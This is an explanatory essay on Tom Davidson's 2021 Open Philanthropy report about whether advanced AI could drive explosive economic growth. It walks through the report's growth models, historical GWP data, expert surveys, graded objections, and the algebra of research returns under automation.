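# How Open Philanthropy's 2021 explosive growth report weighed objections and reached its probability

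## The question the report asked and the growth models behind it

In June 2021 Open Philanthropy, a US grant-making organisation now called Coefficient Giving, published Tom Davidson's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, a long study of whether artificial intelligence could make the world economy grow about ten times as fast as it does today. Davidson (2021) put the chance of this happening before 2100 at about 30%, though he wrote that on a different day he might have said as low as 15% or as high as 60%. He was prepared to defend the weaker claim that the chance is more than 10%, which is the figure he gave in the conclusion of his main text. He calculated the 30% in an appendix by multiplying the chance that capable enough AI arrives in time by the chance that it then has this effect on growth.

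*Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth* (Davidson 2021), a shorter blog post published about a week before the study, gave the same minimum, "at least 10%", but a central estimate of around 25%. The five-point difference between the two central estimates means little given a range as wide as 15% to 60%.

### What growth of 30% a year would look like

Gross world product (GWP) is the value of everything the world economy produces in a year, or world population times average income. Since 1900 it has grown by roughly 3% a year. An economy growing at a yearly rate g doubles in ln 2 / ln(1 + g) years, which is about 23 years at 3% and 2.6 years at 30%. Davidson calls growth above 30% "explosive growth". His appendix specifies that the 30% estimate refers to output per person and to such growth lasting more than ten years. Ten years at 30% would multiply output almost fourteenfold.

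Davidson illustrates the speed by compressing familiar changes into a tenth of the time. Britain and the United States took from about 1880 to 1950 to move their factories from steam and water power to electricity and to wire their homes. At ten times the pace, that would take about seven years. The first commercial mobile phone went on sale in 1983, cost about $10,000 and needed ten hours of charging for half an hour of talk. By 2021, some 3.5 billion people used smartphones. That change would take about four years. The tenfold pace is an average, so fundamental physics, for example, might advance no faster than now if other fields made up the difference. He does not claim that such rapid change would be good for people or for the planet.

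### Why a grant-maker wanted to know

*Modeling the Human Trajectory* (David Roodman, 2020) listed criminal justice reform, farm animal welfare, pandemic preparedness and AI safety among Open Philanthropy's priorities. How much Open Philanthropy should spend on AI depended on how large AI's effects would be and how soon they would come.

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, had already drafted a forecast for what the organisation called transformative AI. In *Forecasting Transformative AI*, a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, she described this as software with as much impact on the world as the industrial or the agricultural revolution. Her draft quantified this as AI that drives GWP to grow by roughly 20–30% a year. She gave it about a 50% chance by 2050 and about 80% by 2100. When she first shared the draft, in *Draft report on AI timelines*, she warned that its particular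 estimates were still very much in flux.

Cotra defined transformative AI by its effect on growth, so any strong economic reasons to expect growth of about 3% a year until 2100 would also be reasons to expect no transformative AI by then. Her 80% estimate would then be badly wrong, whatever the trends in chips and algorithms. Davidson wanted to find out whether economists had such reasons, and he concluded that they do not. A chance of explosive growth above 10% is enough to support that conclusion, which helps to explain why he was content to defend such a low figure.

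The 80% figure is still far above 10%, or even 30%, partly because its meaning changes between the study and the blog post. In the study, it is the chance of AI that makes GWP grow by 20–30% a year. In the blog post, Davidson gives the same 80% as the chance of developing "human-level AI", which describes what machines can do. An economy could have machines that match people at their work and still not double every two or three years, and most of the objections he considered are reasons why it might not.

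### Machines, workers and ideas

Growth economists picture an economy as one giant factory with a handful of inputs. Capital is its machines, buildings and other durable equipment. Labour is the work people do. Technology is know-how, which for Roodman means the knowledge of how to make a smartphone and not the phone. Nobody can measure know-how directly, so economists usually estimate it as total factor productivity (TFP), the part of output that the amounts of labour and capital leave unexplained. A common way to combine the three is

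Y = A × K^α × L^(1−α)

where Y is output, A technology, K capital and L labour, and α is a number between 0 and 1 that fixes how much capital matters relative to labour.

People invest part of each year's output in new machines, so more output brings more capital, and more capital brings more output. An input whose quantity rises when output rises is called "accumulable". On its own, this loop between capital and output produces less and less growth. Davidson imagines someone who builds a billion excellent laptops and gives them to the workers who would gain most, which raises output. A second billion helps less, and after ten billion, another billion hardly matters because nobody is free to use them. In the formula, these diminishing returns come from α being less than 1.

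In the standard model, which Robert Solow developed in the 1950s, lasting growth in income per person has to come from technology, and the model takes the pace of technology as given. Most of the projections to 2100 that Davidson found also take it as given, assuming that technology advances at a constant rate and therefore producing roughly constant growth. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, makes the stronger claim that such models produce steady growth only when the modeller has assumed it, whereas accelerating growth is easy to explain.

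The explanation depends on ideas being what economists call "non-rival", meaning that one person's use of an idea leaves just as much for everyone else. *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (Charles Jones, 2021) gives the example of computers and software. A million workers need a million computers, but the code for a spreadsheet has to be written only once for all of them to use it at the same time.

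*Growth and Ideas* (Jones 2004) uses the example of a chip maker to show how this leads to increasing returns. Suppose the firm builds an identical second factory, with the same machines and materials and equally able workers. It now makes twice as many chips, without having to invent the chip again. If it also has a better design, it gets more than twice the output. Doubling capital and labour therefore doubles output, and doubling knowledge as well more than doubles it. In the formula above, doubling all three quadruples output.

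Roodman works through an example of an economy that reinvests in all its inputs, including technology and people. Each input and output start at 1. Over a generation, investment raises every input to 2. With twice the workers and machines, each producing twice as much, output rises to 4. There is now four times as much to invest, so each input gains 4 and reaches 6. Inputs have tripled, so output rises ninefold to 36. Another generation takes output to 1,764, which is 49 times higher. If technology had stayed at 1, output would have only doubled each generation, from 1 to 2, 4 and 8.

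The plain doubling series is exponential growth, which means its rate stays the same. Growth is super-exponential if its rate rises over time and sub-exponential if its rate falls. If super-exponential growth makes each doubling take half as long as the one before, infinitely many doublings fit into twice the time of the first, so output in the model becomes infinite on a particular date. No real economy can do that, and critics of these models have emphasized this problem.

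### The loop that broke around 1880

Roodman's example only works if labour is accumulable, meaning that a richer economy has more people in it. This was true for most of history. Roodman notes that until about 1800 most people lived barely above subsistence, so a better way to grow wheat or raise sheep fed a larger population at much the same standard of living. A larger population then had more ideas. Jones quotes William Petty, who remarked in 1682 that one is more likely to find an "ingenious curious man" among 4 million people than among 400.

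Davidson illustrates the result with invented numbers. In his example, every hundred new ideas allow the population to double. A small, poor population might need 3,000 years to come up with the first hundred. Later, a larger population takes 1,000 years to come up with a hundred ideas, and a still larger one takes 300. More ideas lead to more output, which supports more people, who come up with more ideas, so growth keeps accelerating.

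From around 1880, families in the richer countries had fewer children even as their incomes rose, a change known as the demographic transition. Extra output now made people richer instead of increasing the population. Extra output still led to more capital and better technology, but on Davidson's reading of the models, these two effects alone are too weak to overcome the growing difficulty of research. If that is right, growth should have stopped accelerating soon after 1880. Frontier growth, meaning the growth of income per person in the technologically leading countries, has stayed at about 2% a year since 1900. This is suggestive evidence for his reading, though most papers on very long-run growth instead describe a one-off change around the industrial revolution.

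Why did growth hold steady, and not fade? Davidson prefers what economists call a semi-endogenous model. It belongs to the wider family of idea-based models, in which research is the ultimate source of rising income per person. Its core is one equation for technological progress:

dA/dt = A^φ × X

Here X is research effort, for instance the number of scientists, and φ (phi) measures how existing technology affects further progress. Past discoveries make researchers more productive if φ is above zero, while each new discovery is harder if φ is below zero, because the easy ones have already been made. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of technology, X / A^(1−φ). Whenever φ is below 1, the denominator rises as technology improves, so the rate can stay constant only if X keeps growing too. X did keep growing in the twentieth century, as the number of researchers grew exponentially.

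In Jones's model, long-run growth in income per person is proportional to growth in the number of researchers, and ultimately to population growth. According to Roodman, world population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and had halved by 2020, and the United Nations expects it to slow further. Without a new source of researchers, the model therefore implies sub-exponential growth this century. This led Davidson to give a probability of about 40% to growth near or below the bottom of its recent range, more than he gave to an explosion.

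### How AI could close the loop again

AI could be the new source of researchers. Davidson uses a deliberately extreme case in which Google announces tomorrow that it has built AI robots able to do every human job more cheaply than a person. Total labour is then people plus robots. Robots are a kind of capital, so the economy can invest output in making more of them, which makes labour accumulable again. More ideas lead to more output, more output to more AI workers, and more AI workers to more ideas. Davidson adds that the AI workers could also strengthen this feedback loop by designing better chips and more efficient software, so that each computer runs more of them.

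Someone who distrusts theories about the last 10,000 years can reach a similar conclusion from models built only to explain growth since 1900. If AI systems can do any work that a person could do with a laptop, a shortage of users no longer limits the value of extra laptops, and another billion would add a great deal to output. In many models, the condition for this is that the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour, which measures how easily one replaces the other, rises above 1. Capital can then raise output without limit even if the number of human workers never changes.

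If machines do everything, the production formula simplifies to Y = A × K. Capital then grows each year at the rate s × A − δ, where s is the share of output that people reinvest and δ is the share of capital that wears out. This rate doesn't fall as capital accumulates, so growth can continue, but it doesn't immediately reach 30%. If people reinvest a quarter of output and 5% of capital wears out each year, growth reaches 30% only when a year's output is 1.4 times the capital stock. Today the capital stock is worth several years of output. Technology would have to improve a great deal first, or people would have to reinvest far more, which is why it matters so much whether AI can do research as well as production. Davidson found that in the models he studied, growth could take a few decades to reach 30% even with AI robots, although he expected it to happen faster.

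Davidson uses a "virtual worker", AI that can do any task a top human worker could do remotely, as a rough threshold. The argument doesn't require perfect robots, because he assumes that such AI would soon solve the remaining problems in robotics. The standard is still demanding, since the AI would have to carry out cutting-edge scientific research, start businesses, and run and upgrade factories. If AI takes over only some tasks, the outcome in the models depends on how fast automation spreads, how much the automated tasks matter, and how steeply the returns to research diminish.

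### Three stories and six objections

Davidson sorts views about the rest of the century into three "stories". In the standard story, growth continues much as it has since 1900, or slows down. In the explosive growth story, the acceleration of the last 10,000 years resumes. People who favor the ignorance story trust neither of these. They argue that growth has risen a great deal in the past for reasons nobody fully understands, so nobody should rule out another rise. Davidson puts some weight on the ignorance story but more on the idea-based account, under which growth slows without advanced AI and probably accelerates with it.

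He then went through the objections to explosive growth, and at the end of the main text graded six of them.

| Objection | Davidson's reply | Verdict in the main text |
|---|---|---|
| Diminishing returns: ideas are getting harder to find | The models already allow for this; with AI workers, research effort can grow fast enough to compensate | Unconvincing |
| Growth of 30% lies far outside the observed range | The same reasoning would once have ruled out growth of 0.3%, and later of 3% | Unconvincing |
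| The models imply infinite output | Every model fails beyond some limit, and some models give explosive growth without the infinity | Unconvincing |
| No sector of the economy shows signs of explosive growth | This counts against the next two decades, and much less against later ones | Partially convincing |
| Limits to automation: a few essential tasks that stay human could hold back everything else | People may automate or work around those tasks in the end, and growth could surge before they bind | Partially convincing |
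| Limits to how fast a human economy can grow, such as regulation, scarce materials and slow experiments | No single limit is certain to apply, and the rewards for removing them would be huge | Partially convincing |

These grades are not fully settled, because the report's long appendix on objections differs from the main text. In the appendix, Davidson rates diminishing returns "partially convincing", one grade higher than in the main text. He gives the same grade to the objection that a century of automation has not raised the growth rate, so there is no reason to expect AI to do so. The main text answers this objection but leaves it out of its closing list. The appendix has no entry for limits on how fast a human economy can grow.

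That last omission matters most, because in the blog post Davidson calls an "unanticipated bottleneck" (any limit that his growth models leave out) "one of the strongest objections". He wrote in the study that he had spent very little time on it. He could answer the objection about diminishing returns with a parameter value, and the objection that 30% growth is unheard of with a graph of past growth. Neither reply works for a limit missing from the models, so he had to rely on judgement.

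## What the long record of growth could show

Extending the steady frontier growth since 1900 leads to the standard story, but the growth rate of GWP rose about a hundredfold between 5000 BCE and 1900, and extending that curve leads to explosive growth within a few decades. Because the recent figures are more accurate, Davidson trusted them more for forecasts of the near future, and he gave the longer record more weight as the forecast reached further ahead. Based on the two trends alone, he would not have ruled out explosive growth by 2100, but he would not have expected it either.

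### What economists expected

The best evidence he found for the standard story was a survey that Peter Christensen and colleagues published in 2018. Experts whom their peers had nominated estimated how fast world income per person would grow, on average, between then and 2100. Each gave a median and four other percentiles. A normal distribution fitted to their combined answers has a mean of 2.06% a year and a standard deviation of 1.12%. No expert's 90th percentile was above 6%, so all of them thought it at least 90% likely that growth would average less than that. (Davidson's main text gives the limit as 5%, his appendix as 6%.)

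An expert could have given such answers and still believed in a 9% chance of explosive growth. Davidson thought this unlikely because the answers fitted normal distributions well, and under those distributions the chance of explosive growth is far less than 1%.

However, the experts' answers exclude less than they appear to, because the question was about average growth over some eight decades, which can stay low even if growth explodes near the end. Growth of 2% until 2090 followed by ten years at 30% averages only about 5%. If the explosion began in 2095, which would still count under Davidson's definition, the average up to 2100 would be about 3.5%, almost exactly the experts' combined 90th percentile. This doesn't mean the experts expected explosive growth, since the fitted curve still gives only about a 0.4% chance of an average above 5%.

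Davidson had three reservations of his own:

- The experts rated their expertise at 6 out of 10 on average, where 5 meant someone who had studied the subject without specialising in it.
- They received growth figures for 1900–2000 and a warm-up question about recent American growth, but nothing about the earlier acceleration or about AI.
- Nobody asked them about explosive growth, or about any outcome they considered less than 10% likely.

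Davidson might have added that the experts probably relied on forecasting methods that assume the answer. The statistical forecasts he looked at assume that growth varies around a fixed long-run average, so they would produce a fixed average even from a record of steadily accelerating growth. He nevertheless called the experts' answers the standard story's most compelling evidence against explosive growth, because people, unlike these models, can allow for a break in the trend. That seems right, although the economists surveyed were not given any reason to expect such a break.

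### Roodman's curve

The opposite forecast comes from Roodman, who fitted a single equation to estimates of GWP since 10,000 BCE:

growth rate = s × Y^B + δ + random shocks

Y is GWP, s reflects how much people invest and the return they get, and δ is a small constant for depreciation. If B is zero, growth is exponential, and if B is above zero, the growth rate rises as the economy gets larger. Roodman estimated B at 0.55, so each doubling of GWP multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.55, or about 1.46.

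Leaving out δ and the shocks, one can solve the equation and get a simple rule:

growth rate = 1 / (B × T)

where T is the number of years left until output becomes infinite. Roodman's median date for that is 2047. In 5000 BCE, T was about 7,050 years, so the rule gives growth of 0.03% a year. In 1400 it was 647 years, which gives 0.28%. According to Davidson, actual growth first passed 0.03% and 0.3% at about those dates. That is a remarkable fit for a formula with no special provision for writing, printing or the compass.

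For 2020 the same rule gives 7%, and actual growth was running at about 3%.

This error greatly affects the forecast. Davidson asked when Roodman's model would first produce a year of growth above 30%, and got a median of 2043, with an 80% range from 2034 to 2065. Those dates are so close partly because the model starts from a median forecast of 7.1% growth around 2020, a rate the world has never reached.

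The fault lies in the model's assumption that random shocks to growth are independent. Roodman tested each observation by fitting the model only to earlier data and checking where the new figure fell in the range of predictions. GWP in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was above the 90th percentile each time, while the figures for 1990, 2000, 2010 and 2019 were all below the 30th. If the shocks were independent, high and low results should be mixed together. Instead they come in runs, which suggests that something lasting sped growth up in the nineteenth century and something lasting has held it back recently. The model cannot represent such lasting influences, so it treats decades of slow growth as a series of unlucky draws and lets growth return to the old curve at once. Independent shocks also tend to cancel out, so the 80% range is too narrow as well as too early.

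Roodman's robustness checks contain another warning. When he used data only up to 2000, the median date for infinite output was 2031. Adding the next nineteen years of data, through 2019, moved the median sixteen years later, to 2047.

Something similar happened to the first forecast of this kind, which Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues made in 1960. They fitted a curve to 2,000 years of population estimates and found that the population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. Roodman thinks they chose the day as a joke. Population growth began to slow within ten years. Roodman's model, fitted to population instead of output, gives a median date of 2175.

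### Starting from today's growth rate

Davidson built a second model to correct the 7% error. He called it the "growth multiplier" model in some places and the "growth differences" model in others. It keeps the idea that growth tends to rise as the economy gets larger, but every forecast starts from the growth rate the world actually has. It works as follows:

1. Divide history into periods in which GWP grew by the same factor, r. If r is 2, each period is one doubling.
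2. Calculate average growth in each period and divide it by average growth in the period before. The result is a growth multiplier. If growth was 2% in one period and 3% in the next, the multiplier is 1.5.
3. Draw one of these past multipliers at random and multiply the latest growth rate by it. This gives the growth rate, g, for the next period.
4. Calculate how many years GWP needs to grow by the factor r at that rate, which is ln r / ln(1 + g). Move forward by that many years and draw again.

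Suppose that history had produced just four multipliers, 2, 1.5, 1.25 and 0.5, and that GWP finished its latest doubling in 2019 with growth of 4%. One run of the model might go like this:

| Doubling | Multiplier drawn | New growth rate | Years to double | Ends in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.25 | 5% | 14.2 | 2033 |
| Second | 2 | 10% | 7.3 | 2040 |
| Third | 0.5 | 5% | 14.2 | 2055 |
| Fourth | 1.5 | 7.5% | 9.6 | 2064 |

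By 2064 this imaginary economy is sixteen times as large as in 2019 but is growing at only 7.5%. Another run might reach 30% growth by 2045, or never reach it. Repeating the exercise many times and noting when each run first passes 30% gives a probability for each date.

Growth has risen by about 40% on average each time the economy has doubled. If every draw multiplied growth by exactly 1.4, an economy that started at 4% growth would pass 30% in about 2056. The model's median date is decades later, partly because slow periods last longer than fast ones. If a draw of 2 raises growth from 4% to 8%, the economy doubles and the next draw comes in nine years, but if a draw of 0.5 lowers growth to 2%, this takes 35 years.

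Davidson preferred to set r at 1.6 and give older multipliers less weight, so that an observation from 1820 counts about half as much as one from 2000, and one from 3000 BCE about a quarter as much. With these settings, the median date for explosive growth is 2093, with a 10% chance by 2036 and a 70% chance by 2200. In about 15% of runs, it never happens.

The 10% date is fairly stable, but the median is close enough to 2100 that small modeling choices can move it to either side. It is 2105 with somewhat less weight on old data, still within the range Davidson considered reasonable, and 2075 with r at 2 and his preferred weights. The model therefore can't establish whether explosive growth this century is more likely than not, even if one accepts everything else about it.

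The 15% chance of "never" depends on one design choice. After each draw, Davidson added a second copy of the drawn multiplier to the pool, so a run of slow growth makes further slow growth more likely. This is reasonable, because anyone who had lived through five slow periods would expect a sixth. Without this feature, the median hardly changes, moving to 2090, but the chance of "never" falls to zero.

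Davidson admitted his model has less theory behind it than Roodman's, and wrote that he did not take its precise numbers seriously at all. He also thought it overcorrects. In Roodman's model a slow half-century has no lasting effect on the growth rate, while in Davidson's the effect never fades, and the truth is probably somewhere in between. For anyone who thinks AI will not affect growth for another thirty years, Davidson suggested delaying the forecast by the same amount. In a version that gives all past data equal weight, this moves the median from 2082 to about 2110.

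### How much depends on the ancient figures

Roodman's figure of $1.6 billion for world output in 10,000 BCE comes from multiplying an estimated population of 4 million by a subsistence income of $400 a year. For many later dates he had population estimates but no income estimates, so he filled the gaps by assuming that income rose and fell with population. As a result, average income in his series drops from $551 to $541 between 1300 and 1400, although historians think that incomes in Europe rose after the Black Death. He used margins of error of 1% for 2000, 25% for 1700, 75% for the year 1 and 100% for 10,000 BCE.

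To see whether this mattered, Roodman lowered every figure in proportion to its uncertainty, then raised every figure the same way. The median date for infinite output moved from 2047 to 2050 in one case and to 2043 in the other. Davidson concluded that errors in the data hardly affect the forecast. He slightly overstated the case when he said that none of Roodman's checks moved the date by five years or more, since using an older set of GWP estimates by the economist Brad De Long moved it by nine years.

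More basically, moving all the figures in the same direction doesn't test whether errors in the data hide when growth accelerated. Any plausible version of the data will show acceleration overall, because growth was far slower in ancient times than it is now. Davidson accepted this point and thought growth might have been roughly constant from 5000 BCE to 1600, in which case the long record would offer much less support for a smooth curve.

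He also tried leaving out the oldest data altogether, with these results:

| Data begin in | Roodman's model: median date of 30% growth | Growth multiplier model: 10% chance by | Growth multiplier model: median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BCE | 2043 | 2036 | 2093 |
| 1 CE | 2051 | 2038 | 2092 |
| 1000 | 2091 | 2037 | 2082 |
| 1300 | 2098 | 2037 | 2089 |
| 1600 | 2171 | 2043 | 2117 |
| 1800 | 2213 | 2059 | 2302 |

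Both medians fall before 2100 if the data begin in 1300 or earlier, and after 2100 if the data begin in 1600 or later. Roodman's model fits the three shortest series badly, and Davidson warned that small changes could move the medians by decades.

The model also runs into trouble with earlier data. When Roodman extended the series back a million years, the fitted model gave early humans a 98% chance of never achieving sustained growth. He and Davidson both replied that the mechanism depends on language, which lets ideas spread, and Davidson added that people could hardly accumulate capital before they settled down. These are sensible reasons to start in 10,000 BCE, but they imply that the equation holds only within a particular era, and the dispute is over whether that era has already ended.

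### One step or a long climb

The table could also fit a history in which growth was slow and steady for thousands of years, the industrial revolution raised it once, and it has been steady since. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher who reviewed drafts of Davidson's report, proposed a version in which the change was gradual and lasted from about 1500 to 1900. A curve fitted to such a history would bend upwards even though nothing was driving growth up before or after the change.

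Davidson tested this by fitting Roodman's model separately to the data before 1600 and after 1800. B was 0.18 for the early data and 0.03 for the later data. At those values, doubling GWP would raise the growth rate by about 13% before 1600 and by 2% after 1800, compared with 46% for the whole record. Most of the acceleration therefore comes from joining the two eras, as one would expect if there had been a single large step. The model's median date for explosive growth is 2951 when it is fitted only to the data up to 1600.

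This isn't strong evidence for the step, because the estimates are unstable. When Davidson started the early series in 5000 BCE instead of 10,000 BCE, B rose from 0.18 to 0.50, almost the value for the whole record. He thought a graph of the data looked more like a steady climb than a step, but admitted that the data hardly distinguish between the two. Garfinkel spent longer on the question and found very little evidence of smooth acceleration before the industrial era.

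Some evidence comes from outside the GWP series. The economist Michael Kremer compared five regions that had been cut off from one another since about 10,000 BCE: Eurasia, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and Flinders Island. If larger populations have more ideas, the regions that started with more people should have ended up with better technology. By 1500, their ranking by technology matched their ranking by initial population. Two random orderings of five items have a 1 in 120 chance of matching, so this is probably not a coincidence. But population may not be the cause, since Eurasia, for instance, also had more plants and animals suitable for farming. Even if Kremer is right about population, his comparison doesn't show how fast growth was rising in any particular century.

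Davidson mainly replied that the step-change view doesn't rule out explosive growth. Growth appears to have stepped up with farming and again with industry, so anyone who rules out another step has to explain why. Robin Hanson, an economist who models history as a series of such steps, tentatively predicted that the next would come by 2100 and that the economy would then double every two weeks or less. Davidson did not trust this forecast, because two or three past steps are too few to reveal a pattern. With so few examples, it is also hard to put any number on the next step.

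### A century without acceleration

Income per person in the United States has grown by about 1.8% a year since 1870, with no sign of acceleration. This seems to be the strongest objection to the case for explosive growth, and it draws on the best data. Gross world product is harder to interpret because poorer countries have been catching up, which adds to its growth without advancing the technological frontier.

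The present lack of acceleration could be a pause like earlier ones. Growth was slow between 200 BCE and 1000 CE, and again between 1200 and 1400, and both times it later sped up. Those pauses were longer than the present one, but world output grew by a factor of only 1.7 during the first and not at all during the second. Since 1970 it has grown by a factor of 5.4, and frontier economies have grown ten- to fifteenfold over their 120 years of steady growth. If acceleration depends on the size of the economy, as Roodman's equation implies, the present pause is by far the largest departure from the curve on record.

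Two further facts make the steady growth harder to reconcile with the curve. Frontier countries have been spending a growing share of their income on research, which should have sped growth up. Some of their growth also came from changes that can only happen once. Davidson cites an estimate that 20–40% of the growth in American output per person over about fifty years came from better use of talent, as women and black Americans entered professions that had largely excluded them. Without such gains, frontier countries would have fallen even further behind the curve.

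Roodman fitted his model to income per person in France, which he used as a stand-in for the frontier. The fitted curve was so steep that the typical simulated history reached infinite income by 6600 BCE. Even when the model predicted each observation from the actual figures before it, every observation since 1870 was below the median prediction.

Davidson did not dispute any of this. He attributed the steady growth to the demographic transition. If that was the cause, the steadiness is weak evidence about a world where richer economies build more AI workers. His reply is only as strong as the theory behind it, which has to be judged on evidence about research and its returns. Davidson thought that people who don't accept his explanation should treat a century of steady growth as a reason to lower the probability of explosive growth, but not a decisive one.

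### Unprecedented rates and infinite output

Davidson gave less credit to two other objections. The first is that 30% annual growth looks absurd because no large economy has sustained much more than 10% (China averaged 9.5% between 1979 and 2018). But 3% would also have looked absurd to an observer in 1750. The second is that growth would have to increase too quickly, since it has never risen tenfold in as little as 80 years. Davidson answered that each tenfold rise has taken less time than the last.

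That answer also implies a rise in growth that did not happen. On Davidson's dates, growth took about 6,400 years to go from 0.03% to 0.3%, and about 500 more to reach 3%, soon after 1900. If the next tenfold rise had been shorter in the same proportion, it would have taken about 40 years, and growth would have reached 30% in the 1940s. The historical pattern shows that unprecedented growth rates do occur, but it is a poor guide to when, because the rise it implies has still not happened some eighty years later.

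The complaint that some growth models predict infinite output goes back to Robert Solow, who joked about models in which a quantity will "exceed any stated bound before Christmas". Davidson compared such models to Newton's mechanics, which works well at lower speeds but fails near the speed of light. A growth model could likewise be accurate for growth of up to 30% a year and fail later, when the economy runs into physical limits.

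Davidson's reply requires the model to stay accurate almost until it breaks down, because by the rule given earlier, growth passes 30% only about seven years before output becomes infinite. But when growth reaches 30%, Roodman's curve puts world output at about 13 times its 2019 level, which is enormous but not obviously impossible. Physical limits depend on how much people produce, not on the date, so the reply holds up against this objection. Some other limit could still keep growth from reaching 30%.

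Roodman looked at what might happen instead of infinite output. He added a slowly renewing stock of natural resources to a version of his model and made production deplete it. Growth accelerated as before, but as the explosion approached, the resource stock collapsed and drove output to zero. He hoped this was unrealistic, since people would presumably change course when they saw resources running out. Still, the simulation shows that a model can avoid infinite output without settling into steady growth. Roodman concluded that the world economy may be less stable in both directions than two centuries of steady growth suggest.

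### Why the objections led to ignorance

Davidson wrote that the objections, taken together, moved him away from the explosive growth story and towards the ignorance story. Most of them are reasons to distrust a curve fitted to past growth, not reasons to accept the standard story. If the ancient data are bad, for example, a forecast of 2043 is unreliable, but it doesn't follow that growth will stay near 2% until 2100. He argued that to be confident it will, one would have to rule out sufficiently advanced AI this century or reject every growth model in which such AI causes an explosion.

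The argument has more force against someone who claims to be certain than against someone who merely thinks explosive growth very unlikely. What people believe after rejecting a bad argument depends on what they believed before they heard it. Davidson's objections leave a reader who was impressed by Roodman's curve uncertain, but they give an economist who already gave explosive growth a 1% chance no reason to change that estimate. Davidson's answer to that economist was that anyone in the past who gave a tiny probability to growth far above the known range would have been badly wrong more than once, so people should allow for extreme outcomes.

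The long record settles little about how likely growth is to speed up again. The growth rate has risen tenfold twice in the 12,000 years since 10,000 BCE. If such rises happen at random over time, a rough estimate of the chance of another in the next 80 years is about 1.3%. If they instead happen at random as the economy grows, the estimate is about 36%, because gross world product doubled between 15 and 16 times over those 12,000 years and would double another 3.4 times in the next 80 at 3% annual growth.

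Both calculations are crude, since they treat changes that took centuries as sudden events and rest on only two examples. They use the same facts and no theory of growth, yet one result is almost thirty times the other. Someone who claims not to know what drives growth has no reason to prefer one to the other. The second is more appealing if ideas and output drive growth, but preferring it for that reason means adopting a theory. "We cannot rule it out" is therefore a good argument against a probability of one in a million, but it gives no basis for choosing between 1% and 30%, so Davidson's claim that the chance is above 10% needs other support.

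Davidson looked for that support in theories of growth and forecasts of AI. He did not use any of the dates from Roodman's model or his own to calculate his 30% probability. He was inclined to trust something between the two models if AI that can readily replace human workers is developed, and the standard story if it is not, so his probability depends almost entirely on whether such AI arrives. He allowed 2% for explosive growth without it, the case where pure ignorance about the causes of growth would matter most.

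## Diminishing returns to research and the 80 percent estimate

The growth theories that Davidson relied on also contain a well-documented reason to doubt explosive growth, which is that research gets harder as technology improves. In the equation introduced earlier,

dA/dt = A^φ × X

A is technology and X is research effort. In 2020 the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated φ at −2.1 from about 80 years of American data on research and productivity.

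At that value, each time technology doubles, it takes about 8.6 (2^3.1) times as much research to keep it improving at the same percentage rate. For technology to improve by 30% a year, research effort would have to more than double every year, reaching about 3,400 times its starting level after a decade. The number of human researchers cannot grow anywhere near that fast. Steeply diminishing returns might also explain why growth stopped accelerating after 1880, in which case AI might not make it accelerate again.

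### How AI workers could outrun harder ideas

Davidson replied that the equation limits what a given amount of research can achieve, but not how fast the amount of research can grow. A richer economy can build more AI workers. If the number of AI researchers grew by 30% a year, technology would eventually improve by about 9% a year, even with φ at −2.1. Growth accelerates if each improvement in technology leads to a larger increase in research than the next improvement requires.

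To find out when this happens, he took a model from the economist Philippe Aghion and colleagues and added a fixed input to make it more cautious:

Y = A^η × K^α × L_Y^γ × W^(1−α−γ)

dA/dt = A^φ × K^β × L_A^λ × W^(1−β−λ)

The top equation describes production and the bottom one describes research. The new symbols are:

- K is capital, which includes AI systems.
- L_Y and L_A are the numbers of people who work in production and in research.
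- W is anything in fixed supply, such as land or the energy that arrives from the sun each year.
- α and β measure how strongly production and research respond to capital. If α is 0.4, 1% more capital raises output by 0.4%.
- η measures how strongly output responds to technology.
- γ and λ measure how strongly production and research respond to human workers. They do not affect the result.

People reinvest a constant share of output in capital. One can then follow a single improvement around the loop:

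1. Technology improves by 1%, which raises output by η%. People invest the extra output in capital, which raises output again, and so on. Capital ends up η/(1−α)% higher.
2. The extra capital raises research effort by β times as much, or ηβ/(1−α)%.
3. Because ideas are now harder to find, research effort has to rise by (1−φ)% to keep technology improving at the same rate.

Growth therefore accelerates if

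ηβ/(1−α) > 1−φ

The economist Philip Trammell found an error in the published proof of this condition and supplied a corrected one.

Davidson rounded φ to −2, which makes the right-hand side 3. He set η to 1, which only fixes the units of technology. Capital receives about 40% of income, so he used 0.4 for both α and β. The left-hand side is then 0.4/0.6, or 0.67, far below 3. A 1% improvement in technology leads to only 0.67% more research, but the next 1% improvement requires 3% more, so the model correctly implies that today's economy is not accelerating.

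If capital's share is the same in production and research, it has to exceed 0.75 for growth to accelerate. Davidson thought this unlikely within two decades but possible by the end of the century. To get there by then, the share would have to rise faster than it has recently. He reported an increase of only 5% in twenty years, and even if he meant five percentage points, the remaining 35 points would take another 140 years at that pace.

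Full automation changes the result because the machines' share then includes labour's. Davidson left 10% for land and other fixed inputs, which gives 0.9/0.1 = 9, well above 3. The published study states this assumption as "α + β = 0.9", which must be a slip, because the left-hand side could then never exceed 0.9 and the condition would fail. Both α and β have to equal 0.9 to give 9.

| Capital's share in production (α) | Capital's share in research (β) | Extra research that a 1% improvement pays for | Extra research that the next 1% needs | Does growth accelerate? |
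|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.67% | 3% | No |
| 0.4 | 0.9 | 1.5% | 3% | No |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 3% | 3% | On the threshold |
| 0.9 | 0.4 | 4% | 3% | Yes |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 9% | 3% | Yes |

Davidson worked out the cases with equal shares, and the same formula gives the two mixed cases. The mixed cases suggest that automating production matters more than automating research. When machines can make more machines with little human help, each improvement in technology increases capital far more.

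With both shares at 0.9, growth would accelerate for any φ above −8, so the result does not depend on the exact estimate of −2.1. It depends more on the share of land and other fixed inputs. If that share were 20%, the left-hand side would fall from 9 to 4, and at 25% it would be at the threshold for acceleration. Their actual share is small. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a review by Trammell and Korinek (2023, revised 2025), puts the share of natural resources below 5% and finds no appreciable rise.

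Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) made a similar calculation in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, a paper from the research group Epoch AI. They found that full automation makes growth accelerate if the exponent on capital is above 0.68. Their threshold is lower than 0.75 because no fixed input limits research in their model. Their figure for research returns also comes from Bloom's team, so their result supports Davidson's algebra but adds no new evidence about how quickly ideas get harder to find.

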